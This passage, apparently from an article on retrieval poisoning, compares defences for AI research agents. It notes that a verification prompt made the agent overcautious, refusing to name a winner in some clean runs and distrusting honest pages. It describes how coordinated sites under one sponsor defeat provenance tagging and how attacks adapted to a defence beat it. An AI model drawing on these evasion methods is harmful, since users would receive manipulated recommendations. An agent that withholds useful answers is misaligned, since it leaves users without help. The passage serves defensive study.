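The verification prompt in the table tells the agent to cross-check its sources and to distrust measurements that only a few of them report. It more than halved the attacker's success rate, and with a third model, Kimi-K3, cut it from 30% to zero. But most of this protection came from the agent drawing fewer conclusions, and it also became suspicious of honest pages. When there was no attack, it named the best product in 86% of runs, compared with 100% without the prompt, and named no winner in 12.5%. Under attack, it found the best product less often than an agent without the prompt.

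An answer that makes no recommendation may be acceptable for a medical question, where a wrong recommendation can do more harm than none, but it is not much use to someone choosing a robot vacuum.

Luo and colleagues developed provenance tagging as a milder alternative. When the agent searches for a named concept, the system checks how many sites had mentioned that concept before the search. If only one had, it labels the pages the search finds. The agent may still read these pages, but it must not let a criterion decide the result if only these pages support it. The reasoning is sound because pages found by searching for a term will contain that term, so they can't independently confirm that it matters.

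Tagging didn't harm the results when there was no attack, and it wrongly labelled only 3.8% of cases. But it prevented eight of the attacker's 32 wins. The label appeared in only 21% of the runs under attack, because the agent often found the measurement on more than one site in its first search.

Several coordinated sites can defeat the method. When a second site also introduced the measurement, tagging reduced the attacker's wins only from 30 to 28 out of 160, a difference that could be due to chance. The method treats two websites as independent sources even when one sponsor owns both.

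Luo and colleagues suggest that site ownership, page history and the date a term first appeared could give better evidence of whether sources are independent. The sites that Clock Tower X runs for Israel would be easy to link, since each carries a notice naming the firm. A sponsor who hides behind different owners would be much harder to identify. A strict rule requiring independent confirmation would also slow the spread of good ideas, because a new safety test may appear on only one laboratory's website at first.

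The second site also shows what happens when the attacker knows the defence. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues surveyed, 14 tested a defence, and almost none of those 14 adapted the attack to it. The others may therefore overstate how well their defences work. Proofs like those for RobustRAG avoid this problem, but only up to a limited number of planted passages.

### Finding the page behind a conclusion

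If planted material gets past these defences, a company may still want to know which pages caused a suspicious answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure the influence of each word in the retrieved documents. In their method, TRACE, the influence of a word is

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ,

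where xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word in the model, x is the whole text and y is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". A large value means that a small change to the word would greatly change how likely the model is to continue with that phrase. TRACE looks for influential words that recur in several documents, then repeats the calculation with each of these words in place of the phrase. If the same influential words keep recurring, it raises an alarm.

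TRACE runs before the model answers, and it can often identify the answer the attacker wanted. An older method, RAGForensics, runs only after someone doubts an answer, and uses a model to examine the documents behind it. With settings that favour detection, TRACE caught 95% to 100% of attacks on three models, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics. TRACE took between one and nine seconds per question, roughly five to eight seconds less than RAGForensics. TRACE needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it to investigate ChatGPT.

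False alarms are a serious problem. With more balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks but raised an alarm on 13% of clean questions. If someone had planted documents for 100 of 100,000 questions, TRACE would flag about 88 of those and about 13,100 clean ones, so only one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screening step, not as an automatic block.

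TRACE's false alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, though this test had only 17 questions. TRACE detects when several documents push the model towards the same answer, which good evidence also does. It would probably miss a planted frame, which can affect an answer without any particular word recurring.

A more direct check is to remove a suspect page and generate the answer again, which applies the counterfactual test to a single answer. This works for frames as well as facts, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. It still seems to be untested as a routine defence, and the number of answers it needs grows quickly. Because answers vary from run to run, a company checking an answer based on five pages might want ten answers with all the pages and ten more with each page removed, or 60 in total.

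The company would also have to remove copies as a group, which increases the cost further. Five pages can form 31 groups, and 20 pages can form more than a million. In practice, someone would have to guess which pages belong together, for instance from shared owners or wording.

Removing a suspect page from a research agent's final evidence isn't enough, because the agent may have found other pages through it. The experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests a way to limit how much of the investigation must be repeated. They reused every step of a run up to the point where the agent first met a planted page, so any difference between two runs had to arise after that point. An agent that saved its steps could likewise return to the point just before the suspect page appeared, block the page and continue from there. If the page had appeared in the first search, the agent would have to repeat almost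 the whole investigation.
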